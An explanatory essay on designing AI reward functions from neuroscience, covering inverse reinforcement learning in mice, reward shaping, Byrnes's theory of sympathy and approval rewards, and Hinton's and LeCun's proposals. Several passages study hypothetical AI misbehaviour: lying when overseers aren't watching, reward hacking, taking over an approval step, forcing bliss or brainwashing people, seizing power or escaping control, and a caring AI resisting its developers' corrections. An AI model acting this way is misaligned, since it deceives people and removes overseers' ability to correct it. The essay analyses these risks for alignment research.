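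Songbirds are the best example of how a brain rewards something more abstract than food. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note sounds better than expected and fall quiet when it sounds worse. The bird's brain suppresses these signals when it sings to a potential mate. The reward for a note therefore depends on what the bird remembers and who is listening, so researchers could not work it out from a recording of the song alone.

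### A reward inferred from a mouse's choices

When researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to an animal, they usually assume that it takes better options more often but not always, according to a rule such as

P(left) / P(right) = e^(Q_left − Q_right)

Here Q is the return the animal expects after each turn. If a mouse turns left 80% of the time, its expected return on the left is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A program then searches for rewards that would produce the differences inferred at every junction.

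In 2022 Zoe Ashwood, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues applied this approach to mice exploring a labyrinth. Earlier methods assumed a fixed reward, which doesn't suit an animal that drinks until it has had enough and then goes elsewhere. Their method describes the reward at place s and time t as a weighted sum of maps:

r(s, t) = w₁(t)m₁(s) + w₂(t)m₂(s) + …

Each map m assigns a number to every place in the labyrinth, and the weights w can rise and fall as the mouse's goals change. The researchers recovered interpretable reward functions from the paths alone for two groups of mice, one of which was short of water. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers changing rewards from the behaviour of mice in a maze. But its method works only when the world consists of separate states, such as the junctions of a maze, which isn't the case for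 most animal and human behaviour.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a reward from the movements of mice and compares it with their recorded dopamine levels. The mice moved about freely, with no task to complete. Earlier work had shown that a simulated agent rewarded with the recorded dopamine levels reproduced the order in which mice switched between movements. In the new study, models that gave each movement a fixed reward matched the dopamine moderately well, and those that allowed the reward to vary matched it better.

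This suggests that behaviour contains information about signals inside the brain. However, the best model assumed that rewards follow a lopsided distribution, and the researchers chose that shape because dopamine was already known to vary this way. The comparison also treats dopamine as the reward, whereas on the standard account it signals a prediction error.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

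Armstrong and Mindermann's problem was that an observer can't separate what people want from how they plan, because people make mistakes. But even if an animal planned perfectly, its behaviour wouldn't reveal its reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inference "ill-posed" because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of such reward functions in 1999. Give every situation s any number Φ(s) (phi), and add this to the reward for each move from s to the next situation s′:

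γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole course of events, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every Φ except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The animal can't change where it started, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan and the best plan stays the best. Engineers call this reward shaping, and use it to give a learning program hints without changing what it should learn to do.

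Suppose a mouse walks down a corridor to some water, passing a halfway point. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 0.5 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere:

| | Reward for water only | The same reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the halfway point | 0 | 0.45 |
| Going from there to the water | 1 | 0.5 |
| Going back from there to the start | 0 | −0.5 |
| Return from walking straight to the water | 0.9 | 0.9 |

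A mouse with either reward function does best by walking straight to the water. The same ambiguity affects the homeostatic reward, which rewards an animal for reducing its drive D. Setting Φ = −D in the formula shows that an animal would behave identically if, instead of a reward for eating, it received a penalty of (1 − γ)D at every step. Nobody could tell from behaviour alone whether its brain rewards eating or penalises hunger.

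The ambiguity does no harm if designers copy the whole reward function, but they may copy only the part they could observe. Suppose the corridor has one-way doors, so that no mouse goes back. Researchers might conclude that reaching the halfway point is worth 0.45 and reaching the water 0.5, without discovering the −0.5 for turning round. An agent with these rewards in a corridor with two-way doors could pace between the start and the halfway point forever, earning 0.45 every second step, for a return of 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37. Finishing at the water would earn only 0.9, so the agent would never get there, much as OpenAI's boat never finished its race.

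Observing the mice in both corridors would have revealed the mistake. More generally, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will carry over to new environments if the observed ones differ enough in how actions lead from one state to another, even if other rewards fit the behaviour equally well. If the reward is meant to capture human interests, though, the new environment might be one in which an agent has far more power than any person has ever had, and nobody can observe how people behave with that much power.

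### What recordings could add

Recordings of dopamine could narrow the choice. The formula for the prediction error can be rearranged to give the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Once a monkey has learned that a tone predicts juice, the juice causes no prediction error, so δ is 0. If the monkey's estimate of future reward, V, was 1 before the juice and 0 after it, the reward is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Nobody records V directly, but it equals the monkey's starting estimate plus all the earlier corrections. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and the monkey corrects it by half of each error. If the errors are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, they add up to 2, so V rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1. Researchers could therefore calculate the reward from a complete record of the errors, as long as they also knew how fast the monkey learns and what it expected at the start.

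Even dopamine recordings that begin at birth can't distinguish an inborn reward from an inborn expectation. For example, a mouse might get a reward only for water but be born with an estimate of 0.5 for the halfway point. On its first walk, its errors would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at the halfway point and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the water. A mouse with the shaped reward and no starting expectations would have the same errors on that walk and every later one.

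Whether evolution pretrained the cortex and striatum therefore affects what recordings can show. If Byrnes is right that it didn't, the learning system starts without useful expectations, and the earliest prediction errors reflect the reward. If it did, those errors reflect both the reward and the innate expectations. Researchers could then trace where a signal comes from, or stimulate the cells that seem to produce it, to find out whether it starts in the steering system.

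Mineault and colleagues recommend combining inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings, a combination few researchers have tried. They also want more studies of natural behaviour. Most experiments on human reward use gambling games or similar tasks, which isolate a single mechanism and show little about why people seek company or affection.

### Brain signals as feedback

Engineers have also given a learning agent feedback straight from people's brains, without working out a reward function first. When someone sees a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a brief signal called an error-related potential. In 2017 Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues used it to teach a robot which action should follow which hand gesture. Seven volunteers took part with a simulated robot and seven with a real one. The software detected the signal with a balanced accuracy of 91% in the simulation and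 90% with the real robot, which was enough for the robot to learn. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for mistaken and for correct actions.)

Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 when the software detects the signal and +1 when it doesn't, and the software is right 91% of the time whether or not the signal is present. A correct action then earns 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 on average, and a mistake earns −0.82. The noise slows the learning but doesn't change which action is best.

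But the error signal shows only that somebody noticed a mistake. If the agent in the laboratory took over the approval step without the manager noticing, her brain would produce no error signal, and the agent would get the highest score. The signal has the same weakness as a thumbs-up button, although she doesn't have to press anything. Researchers usually trace the signal to the cortex, so in Byrnes's terms it depends on what she has learned to expect and doesn't directly measure her innate reward.

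### Whether human reward is a good target

Designers could make an agent that tries to increase people's reward, as defined by the brain's reward function, or they could give the agent a similar reward function of its own. The philosopher Patrick Butlin examined the first idea in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He notes that people value things through desires and preferences as well as reward functions. He argues that there is some reason to think an agent serving human reward would help people lead good lives, but that unsettled questions in psychology make this very uncertain.

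An agent that worked to increase people's reward would, for example, have a reason to give an addictive drug to someone who refuses it. Innate rewards can also become outdated. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the herds arrive at the wrong time. People similarly have a drive for energy-rich food that suited their ancestors better than it suits people who can get such food easily.

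Using the reward function as a model avoids some of this, because the agent wouldn't be trying to increase anyone's reward. But a faithful copy would give it human faults. An agent with human hunger would want food for itself, and one with a human drive for status might want to be in charge. Mineault and colleagues say that alignment "does not mean replicating human loss functions exactly". They would keep the useful drives and discard those behind aggression, power-seeking and flattery. They also suggest that AI systems should want different things from people, because species that compete for the same niche tend to come into conflict.

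Choosing which drives to keep requires a judgement that brain recordings can't provide. It may also be hard to remove one drive without affecting the others. Chen and Macosko describe the steering system as a set of checks and balances among many opposing drives. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by a co-author of the NeuroAI review, says that researchers don't know how the brain balances competing rewards. An agent with only the pleasant human drives would be a new kind of mind, so the fact that most people turn out reasonably well would be weaker evidence that the agent would too.

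The approach also depends on how developers build their agents. Marblestone accepts that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's picture of the brain won't contribute much to AI safety. Even if future agents resemble brains, he expects that testing the picture would take huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Neuroscientists understand the rewards for food fairly well, partly because companies want to treat obesity. According to Mineault and colleagues, they know much less about the rewards behind affection, parental care and other social instincts, which designers would most want to copy.

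## Rewards modelled on human sympathy and the wish for approval

Neuroscientists have not found the circuits that make people care about one another, but Byrnes has a detailed guess about how they work. He thinks a single circuit in the steering system, the inborn part of the brain that supplies rewards, produces both compassion and the wish to be liked. It gives people what he calls sympathy reward when they believe that someone they like feels good, and approval reward when they believe that someone they like thinks well of them. Developers could try to give an agent similar rewards, so that harming people would lower its reward even when nobody could catch it.

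### From a face to a feeling

Suppose a man realises that a confusing remark his boss, Zoe, made an hour ago was a compliment. He feels a burst of pleasure, although the steering system that produces it has no concept of Zoe or compliments. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) he suggests how the brain might solve it.

The process starts with crude inborn detectors. The brainstem can react to a skittering spider without any understanding of spiders, and it will react to a centipede too. Byrnes thinks it detects human faces, voices and ways of walking just as crudely. Each of these detectors switches on the same signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of one's own species.)

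Detectors that respond only to what is in front of a person can't explain why he cares about a friend who has moved abroad. Byrnes therefore adds one of his Thought Assessors, a predictor that learns which thoughts accompany the flag. Those thoughts can later switch the flag on by themselves.

The predictor could easily learn the wrong association. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a predictor that learned from every thought would connect the fright with the singer. Byrnes thinks the steering system prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, which drives out the daydream, and by letting the predictor learn only while attention is on what the person sees. During daydreams and memories, the predictor still produces an output but does not learn.

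The steering system must then detect what the other person feels. The learning system has concepts for feelings such as stress, which it normally keeps in line with signals from the person's own body. A second predictor learns how these concepts relate to the body's state. Byrnes proposes that when the flag comes on, the steering system briefly disconnects the concepts from the body. The concepts then follow the person's other thoughts, which at that moment are about somebody else. If the man looks up and sees that Zoe is tense, his concept of stress becomes active because of her rather than his own heartbeat. The predictor signals stress while the flag is on, and the steering system treats the combination as stress in another person.

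This process takes a fraction of a second, and the man may not notice it. If Zoe is a tyrant, a separate predictor that works from what he sees can signal that a bad conversation is coming, even if she looks relaxed. On this account, people have inborn reactions to what others seem to feel but not to what others see or think, so the steering system cannot respond to the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, for example.

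### One circuit, two rewards

To turn this into a reward, the circuit needs to know whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and how much the encounter matters. Byrnes describes the arrangement in diagrams. Simplified into a formula, it is roughly

r = T × F × A × P

T is 1 while the flag is on and 0 otherwise. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A is a burst of physical arousal that reflects how much is at stake, and P is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. If a friend (F = 1) seems unhappy (P = −0.6) in an encounter that matters (A = 2), the reward is −1.2. If she were an enemy (F = −1), her unhappiness would give a reward of +1.2, which is how Byrnes explains spite.

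The same circuit can produce approval reward. It responds strongly when other people make eye contact with a person, turn to face him or call out to him. They are usually thinking about him at those moments, so their feelings are mostly about him, and he learns to want them to like him. Someone whose circuit also responds to distant voices and people at the edge of his vision will learn more about how others feel in general. Byrnes thinks this is why some people crave admiration but show little compassion, while others are compassionate but have little desire for admiration.

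He would give an AI agent sympathy and approval but not spite, perhaps by never letting F fall below 0. But if the agent recognises other people's feelings using concepts of its own feelings, leaving out a major human emotion might make it worse at understanding people.

### Which parts have support

Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the brief reading of another person's feelings. He calls the reward circuit much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". The evidence is also stronger for the detectors than for the circuit. Almost all animals have inborn ways of behaving towards their own species, which they could hardly have without detecting one another. But Byrnes acknowledged in a discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025) that scientists have not yet identified the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy.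 He expects to find two groups of cells that inhibit each other, because the hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness that way.

Rats sometimes help other rats, which fits the theory but can be explained without it. Byrnes points out that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He suggests testing the theory more directly by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying each group of cells they reach. He again described the theory as a sketch in a May 2026 preprint, also titled *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says the theory needs wiring diagrams and other experimental data.

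Research on pride supports the general idea of an internal reward for conduct that others value. A 2018 study by Daniel Sznycer and colleagues described pride as such a reward, according to Estrada's report for the University of California, Santa Barbara. Leda Cosmides, who co-wrote the study, said that people need some way to predict what will bring approval and can't just discover it after the fact. Byrnes's theory also requires this kind of prediction. But Cosmides thinks that the cortex has inborn modules, which Byrnes denies, so agreement about what pride does tells us little about how the brain produces it.

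One reader of *Social drives 2* doubted that approval reward could explain why people punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes. The reader argued that punishing someone wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign of good values, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes suggested that people first become angry with those who make their lives worse, and that onlookers then learn to infer people's values from what makes them angry. He admitted that he had not worked out the first step in detail.

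### The undetected lie

In the earlier example of a behaviour-based reward, the agent received 1 for an undetected lie and −10 for a detected one, so the expected reward for lying was 1 − 11p, where p is the probability of detection.

Now suppose the agent also loses c whenever it believes that its lie has hurt someone. The expected reward becomes

1 − 11p − c

If c is greater than 1, this is negative even when p is 0. With a c of 1.2, the 50 careful lies that earned the agent 39 points in the earlier example would earn 39 − 60 = −21 points. The agent would do best by never telling a harmful lie, so it would gain nothing from learning when its overseers aren't looking.

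The size of the gain still matters, because an undetected lie that gains 5 would bring a net reward even with this penalty. The kind of lie also matters, because sympathy reward can favour lies that make people feel better. If the assistant tells the doctoral student that her results look superb, she feels better, and sympathy reward favours the lie until she finds out. Some other motive is needed to discourage kind lies like this.

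A reward like this has to depend on the agent's internal states. In the approach Byrnes leans towards, an agent watches a lot of video of people and forms its own concepts of their emotions, and programmers then find and label those concepts inside its network. The reward function could then respond when the agent thinks someone is suffering. Programmers could also give the agent emotions of its own, as in the human circuit. A full working model of human emotions would help with either approach, but nobody has one.

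The reward also has to cover people who aren't there. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses a spider to explain the difficulty. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, a person could feel better by closing his eyes, and he would learn that a spider he can't see is harmless. The brain avoids this because its predictor also produces a bad feeling when he believes a spider is near but can't see it.

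But a person's absence must not always count as a prediction error. Suppose the predictor outputs 1 for the thought of a friend in pain, and each update halves its error. If the correct output were set to 0 whenever the friend was absent, five such thoughts would reduce the predictor's output to about 0.03. Byrnes thinks the predictor avoids this by learning only when a person is present, so people don't gradually stop caring about absent friends.

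He tests this idea in *Reward Function Design* by imagining that an all-powerful being offers his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He will never meet them, and nobody will know what he did. He refuses because thinking about their deaths is itself unpleasant. An agent with a behaviour-based reward would have no such reason to refuse, and it would have learned from earlier, smaller offers that pressing the button brings a reward.

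### Looking away

Sympathy reduces the agent's reward only while it thinks about the person it has harmed. Suppose an undetectable lie brings a reward of 1, and thinking about the victim subtracts c. If the agent thinks about the victim in a proportion m of its lies, the average reward is 1 − cm. When c is 1.2, lying has a positive average reward once m falls below about 83%. The agent might reach this point without planning to, because it can avoid the penalty by thinking about anything else.

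People do this too. *Social drives 1* lists several ways to escape the discomfort of someone else's suffering, and each changes a term in the formula:

| Term | What the observer can do |
|---|---|
| T, thinking of a person | Think about something else, or see an automaton instead of a person |
| F, friend or enemy | Start to see the sufferer as an enemy |
| A, importance | Decide that the sufferer doesn't matter much |
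| P, apparent feeling | Persuade himself that the sufferer is fine |

Keeping F at 0 or above would stop an agent from enjoying anyone's pain, but it would leave the other escapes open. Designers also can't solve the problem just by making sympathy stronger. Byrnes uses the analogy of litter in a park. A visitor may pick up one piece, but will probably walk to a cleaner area if there is a skip's worth. A larger c deters more lies as long as the agent thinks about its victims, but it also gives the agent more reason to avoid thinking about them.

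Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever pay attention to suffering friends. Anxiety can force their thoughts back to the friend, people seem to have an inborn interest in one another, and it is pleasant to imagine being seen as compassionate. He would probably give an agent some reward just for paying attention to people. That should help if the reward outweighs the discomfort of what the agent notices.

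### Forced bliss and flattery

On its own, sympathy reward would make an agent want people to feel pleasure, whether or not they had agreed to how it was produced. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a powerful agent strapping everyone to tables and putting them on heroin drips. He sees a weaker form of the same motive in people, for example in the history of lobotomies. People can also exploit an agent's sympathy. If the laboratory's agent gave machines to whichever research group seemed most upset, each group would have a reason to exaggerate its distress.

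Approval reward alone produces different problems. If an agent wants people to be pleased with its answer now, it will give a convincing answer, which may not be correct. If it wants them to be pleased eventually, it has a reason to take control and brainwash them. It might even alter their brains so they could admire it more than any human now can.

Byrnes hopes for something better from combining the sympathy and approval rewards because approval reward also produces pride. People imagine how they look to those they admire, by his guess 10,000 times a day, and each time they get a faint version of the reward for real approval. If a man's friends like baggy jeans, he feels a little proud when he wears a pair, even if none of them is there.

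This reward comes during the act and doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Some people care about how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, and nobody can win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. Someone who takes pride in being honest has a reason not to tell a pleasing lie, even one that nobody would ever discover. Byrnes thinks this kind of pride usually stops people from forcing happiness on others. Sympathy gives a proud agent a reason to care how people's lives go.

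### How a goal about conduct restrains a goal about results

An agent can care about its conduct without trying to maximise good conduct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, gives the example of an agent that won't lie now even if refusing will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. The agent considers whether the action in front of it is a lie, rather than trying to minimise lying.

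Byrnes combines such a goal with a goal about results, as he did for his paperclip agent. Suppose the doctoral student's assistant considers three plans on her third night of little sleep. It scores each for how much better she would feel and for how proud it would be to act that way. All the numbers are invented:

| Plan | Her feelings | Its conduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run her simulations and say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
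| Remind her once that she needs sleep | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Have a mood-lifting drug slipped into her coffee | 9 | −10 | −1 |

The reminder gets a small conduct penalty because she asked the assistant to stop mentioning the time, but it still scores highest. With sympathy alone, the drug would have scored highest. The conduct goal keeps the assistant from choosing the drug, but the assistant still wants to help her.

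The balance depends on how strongly the agent feels sympathy. Byrnes considers an optimistic argument that, since extremely strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and extremely weak sympathy has no effect, some strength in between should be useful without overriding everything else. He also gives a pessimist's reply that this argument isn't conclusive, and that it doesn't help much if nobody knows the right strength.

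In the example, suppose the agent multiplies its score for her feelings by w before adding the score for its conduct. It gives the reminder if w is between 1/3 and 1.5, says nothing below that range, and drugs her above it. If the agent becomes powerful enough to find a drug that would improve her feelings by 90, with the same conduct penalty of 10, it will use the drug whenever w is above about 0.11. The reminder still requires a w above 1/3, so no value of w now produces it. The optimist's safe range can therefore disappear as an agent grows more capable, unless its aversion to bad conduct grows along with what it could achieve.

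The pessimist also worries that an agent that wants universal bliss but also wants to respect social norms might slowly shift the norms until forced bliss became acceptable. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, because an agent blocked from one harmful route takes the nearest one still open. The optimist answers that an agent proud of its conduct could notice the pattern and disapprove of it. A single powerful agent could also plan ahead to protect its values, unlike a society, whose values may drift because nobody is steering them.

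The pessimist accuses the optimist of inconsistency, since a conduct goal was supposed to be safe because it didn't aim at the future. The optimist replies that the agent could take pride in its whole life story, which includes both how it acts now and the future it helps bring about. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but could well occur in practice. The objection still matters, because the more an agent's pride depends on how the future turns out, the more reason it has to control that future.

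### Who counts as a person

An agent with social rewards has to decide who they apply to. It may care about humans as little as most people care about bacteria if it draws the boundary too narrowly, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it draws the boundary too widely.

Human detectors reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people and cultures disagree about cases in between, such as flies. The boundary can also move. Someone who thinks of bees as machines may start to care about them after reading an essay, or because his friends do. People can also stop caring when it becomes uncomfortable.

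Psychologists have measured dehumanisation, or seeing others as less than human, by asking people which complex emotions they think another group can feel, as Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues explain in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*. Hostile emotions can also promote dehumanisation. Both findings fit Byrnes's account, in which people withhold sympathy from those they dislike or whose feelings they don't register, but neither tests the circuit he proposes.

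For an AI agent, engineers could replace the brainstem's detectors with ordinary software that recognises faces and speech. Byrnes would tune the agent to care about people but not animals. Animals would then do well only as far as people wanted them to. He thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them, but in many cases it does require one.

### Good conduct without equals

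Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether an agent far more powerful than everyone else would still behave well. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. A superhuman agent might find lying so safe that it would never think of being caught. The pessimist he imagines concludes that the wish for approval makes people cooperate only when they are similarly powerful and can shame one another. People with unchecked power often behave badly, and people cut off from others can lose their bearings.

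The optimist asks Byrnes to examine his own motives more closely. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he readily disagrees with people in public, knowing that it will annoy them. So he seems to fear failing to be an honest person more than losing people's approval. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

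Byrnes's own reaction to small lies and a favourable view of one politician are weak evidence about a machine that could overpower everyone. He concludes only that some motives governing conduct can survive a great imbalance of power, and that they don't arise automatically. He distinguishes them sharply from fear of punishment. An agent that only fears being caught will wait until it has a really good plan, as the strong agent in the laboratory does.

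### When to stop learning

Developers must decide whether an agent's reactions to good and bad things should keep changing. Suppose the agent has learned to recognise distress from faces and voices, and the reward system keeps correcting it with new examples. New technology could make those corrections wrong. If people start meeting through avatars that always smile, for example, the agent will learn from the corrections that everyone is happy.

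If the developers stop the corrections before this happens, the agent will keep learning about the world and may come to think of people mainly in terms of brain chemistry. Its old reaction to distress depended on patterns in its earlier thinking, which may now be absent or mean something else.

Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", and describes a similar dilemma for values. If developers lock in a value, such as the belief that torture is bad, they prevent moral growth, and the result may break when circumstances change radically. If they lock in nothing, they can't predict what the agent will want later.

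He finds all of these options intuitively unacceptable. He used to rule out one approach because of the first danger, switch to another, then rule that out because of the second. He now points out that human societies face the same dilemmas without AI. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating the reactions and leave values open, as humanity does now, and trust the agent to protect the values that matter to it. That trust depends on the agent already having good values, and human societies have never had one member who could change everyone else's circumstances overnight.

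According to Byrnes, the human brain compromises by updating its social predictors only when people are present. He once thought these pauses in updating largely explained why people refuse to harm distant strangers. He now thinks that pauses alone produce things like phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends mainly on tying reward to the right thing, such as a belief that the strangers are happy.

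### A truth-seeking agent

To get an agent that is proud of honest conduct, developers would have to influence what it takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways a man might become a proud wine expert. His friends might admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it to impress them. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then feel proud of being like them.

Starting an agent with a wish for other people's approval seems risky, because developers could choose whose approval it wants but not how it tries to get it. If it wants one person's approval, every reward it receives will involve that person being pleased, but not every reward will involve honesty. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the person's immediate reaction depends on how honest it seems.

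He therefore prefers to start with a desire, a dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding things. This desire alone isn't enough, since any capable agent has a reason to understand the world and could keep what it learned to itself. But he thinks that in some people, including himself, it combines with approval reward to produce pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He suspects some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, but isn't sure how it works.

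Byrnes imagines giving such an agent read-only access to every book and website and having it discuss with people how the world could survive the arrival of superintelligence. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" because it would keep arguing when people were making an important mistake. An ordinary helpful assistant would be more likely to drop the subject, since people don't usually find persistent disagreement helpful. He also considers an agent that would decide what to do and do it without asking. He expects that this agent would almost certainly escape human control, so its idea of a good future would have to be exactly right.

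One reader suggested a risk-averse agent instead. Byrnes replied with an example in which the agent has a 50% chance of taking over successfully, and every other outcome ends in disaster unless people act on its honest advice. However risk-averse the agent is, it would prefer honest advice to rebellion only if the advice had a more than 50% chance of working, which he doubts. This is Forethought's condition again, that cooperation must be more likely to succeed than a takeover. An agent that valued telling the truth for its own sake would have a reason to give honest advice even when people were likely to ignore it.

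Byrnes calls the truth-seeking agent his favourite plan, but he also hates it and expects it to fail. The alternatives he can think of seem even worse to him. People might not believe the agent's warnings. The agent might be wrong, or it might care so much about the future that it escaped to act on its own conclusions. If it cared too little, it would do the job badly. Byrnes tentatively believes that some level of concern between these extremes would work, because some people seem to have it. He also recognises that the plan amounts to copying part of his own temperament, which may be why it appeals to him.

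His pessimist calls the scheme a needlessly complicated Rube Goldberg machine and doubts it would survive new technology or an agent able to modify itself. His optimist is encouraged that studying humans has revealed a method nobody would otherwise have thought of, and hopes a simpler principle lies behind it.

### Whether kindness needs its own circuit

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally from the way brains learn what is rewarding, and did not have to evolve separately for its social benefits. A learner that knows its own pain is bad may extend that judgement to similar situations, including someone else's pain. If he is right, brains acquire empathy without a special circuit, so AI designers may not need to copy one.

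In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about things that share some features, as a person can about tofu and feta. His theory of learning also gives reason for doubt, because another person's injury doesn't hurt the observer's body. Even if the observer at first reacted to the injury as his own, experience would correct the reaction unless some innate reward supported it.

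People could also learn to be kind because kindness makes others treat them well. This probably explains much everyday politeness. But if it explained all kindness, people should stop being kind when it no longer benefits them, and an agent that had learned kindness this way would be kind only while it needed people. Byrnes also cites research on heritability, and attributes differences in adult personality mainly to the strength of inborn drives rather than to upbringing. The research is evidence for some inherited influence on character, but not for his particular circuit.

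Language models offer another route, because they learn from text written by people who already have values. Carlsmith notes that they learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean very early in training. An agent can understand these ideas without caring about them, but he thinks learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives. Fairly basic training has also produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that people who treat each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard often refuse to count the successes as evidence that it is easier.

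He thinks these models' motives may prove to be quite unlike ours, and some of their recorded reasoning gives him the creepy impression of a strange, alien mind. He asks how human-like their motives need to be. He accepts that even small errors in an agent's long-term goals could be disastrous if the agent is to shape the whole future according to them. But he would rather build agents that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He thinks their refusals could be reliable enough in practice, just as an image classifier can be good enough to use even if it makes some mistakes no person would make.

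In Carlsmith's terms, whether an agent rebels depends on how satisfied it is without rebelling, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it fears failure, and how averse it is to the act itself. Pride in honest conduct would help inhibit rebellion, but a less human motive might work as well if it produced the same refusals. Developers can also limit the agent's opportunities to rebel, so that its inhibitions only have to hold in the situations it actually meets.

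Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in agents smarter than people, partly because people would struggle to predict how those motives apply in a new case. He wants to use such agents for as short a time as possible, mainly to help make the next ones safe. That may not be possible in the case Byrnes is planning for, in which other groups can copy a powerful AI within a year or two.

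## Building parental care and empathy into agents

Carlsmith would settle for agents that reliably refuse to seize power, at least for a while. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of machines much cleverer than themselves, and wants AI systems to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. Neuroscientists have found some of the brain cells behind parental care, and several research teams have built small agents with something like guilt, shared distress or empathy.

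The exact goal of such an agent matters. A mother who wants her baby to be well and a neighbour who wants the crying to stop may both get up in the night, but earplugs would satisfy only the neighbour, because they block the sound without helping the baby.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton made his proposal in August 2025 at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would fail, and that people should relate to a superintelligent AI as a child does to its mother. In a later talk in Toronto, reported by BetaKit, he said AI systems should care more about people than about themselves. He also expects only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones.

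In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he compared an AI that can rewrite its own code to a mother who longs to sleep while her baby cries (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). She wouldn't give up the instinct that keeps her awake, because she knows the baby would suffer without it. A caring AI should likewise not want to delete its care.

This argument works if the agent judges the deletion by its current values and cares strongly enough. Suppose deleting its care would gain the agent 20 points on its own projects but lower people's welfare by 50 points. If the agent counts their welfare as much as its projects, the deletion scores 20 − 50 = −30, so the agent keeps its care. If it weights their welfare at only 0.3, the deletion scores 20 − 15 = 5, so the agent goes ahead. An agent like the neighbour would delete its care at any weight,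 because it only wants to stop being disturbed.

An agent that wants to keep caring about people also has a reason to stop its developers from changing it. Its resistance would protect people from a careless update, but if the agent had learned to care about people in slightly the wrong way, its developers might find correcting it as hard as talking a mother out of loving her child.

Hinton offers no method for building this. In Toronto, he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". In August 2026 he told CNN that "we have to figure out how" to make AI systems benevolent, according to Egan's *Godfather of AI*. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* also criticises the proposal as theoretical and says nobody has demonstrated a way to carry it out.

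USBE and Information Technology's *Godfather of AI presents dangers and opportunities* lists three questions from Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI governance: whether anyone can program an instinct, whether "care" is the right word for a machine, and whether people should build machines that might threaten human survival. Hinton has some sympathy with the concern behind the last question, since he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. He proposes AI mothers because he thinks more powerful AI is coming anyway.

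### Fixed objectives and guardrails

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton had proposed a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". In LeCun's version, engineers would build a system so that it could act only to achieve the objectives people gave it, within fixed guardrails. In symbols, the agent would choose the plan a with

the lowest task cost C(a), among plans for which g₁(a) ≤ 0, g₂(a) ≤ 0, and so on

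Each g measures how much a plan violates one guardrail. According to The Decoder, LeCun's guardrails include empathy, subservience to humans, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging a robot arm when someone is near. He compares the guardrails to the drives that animals evolved.

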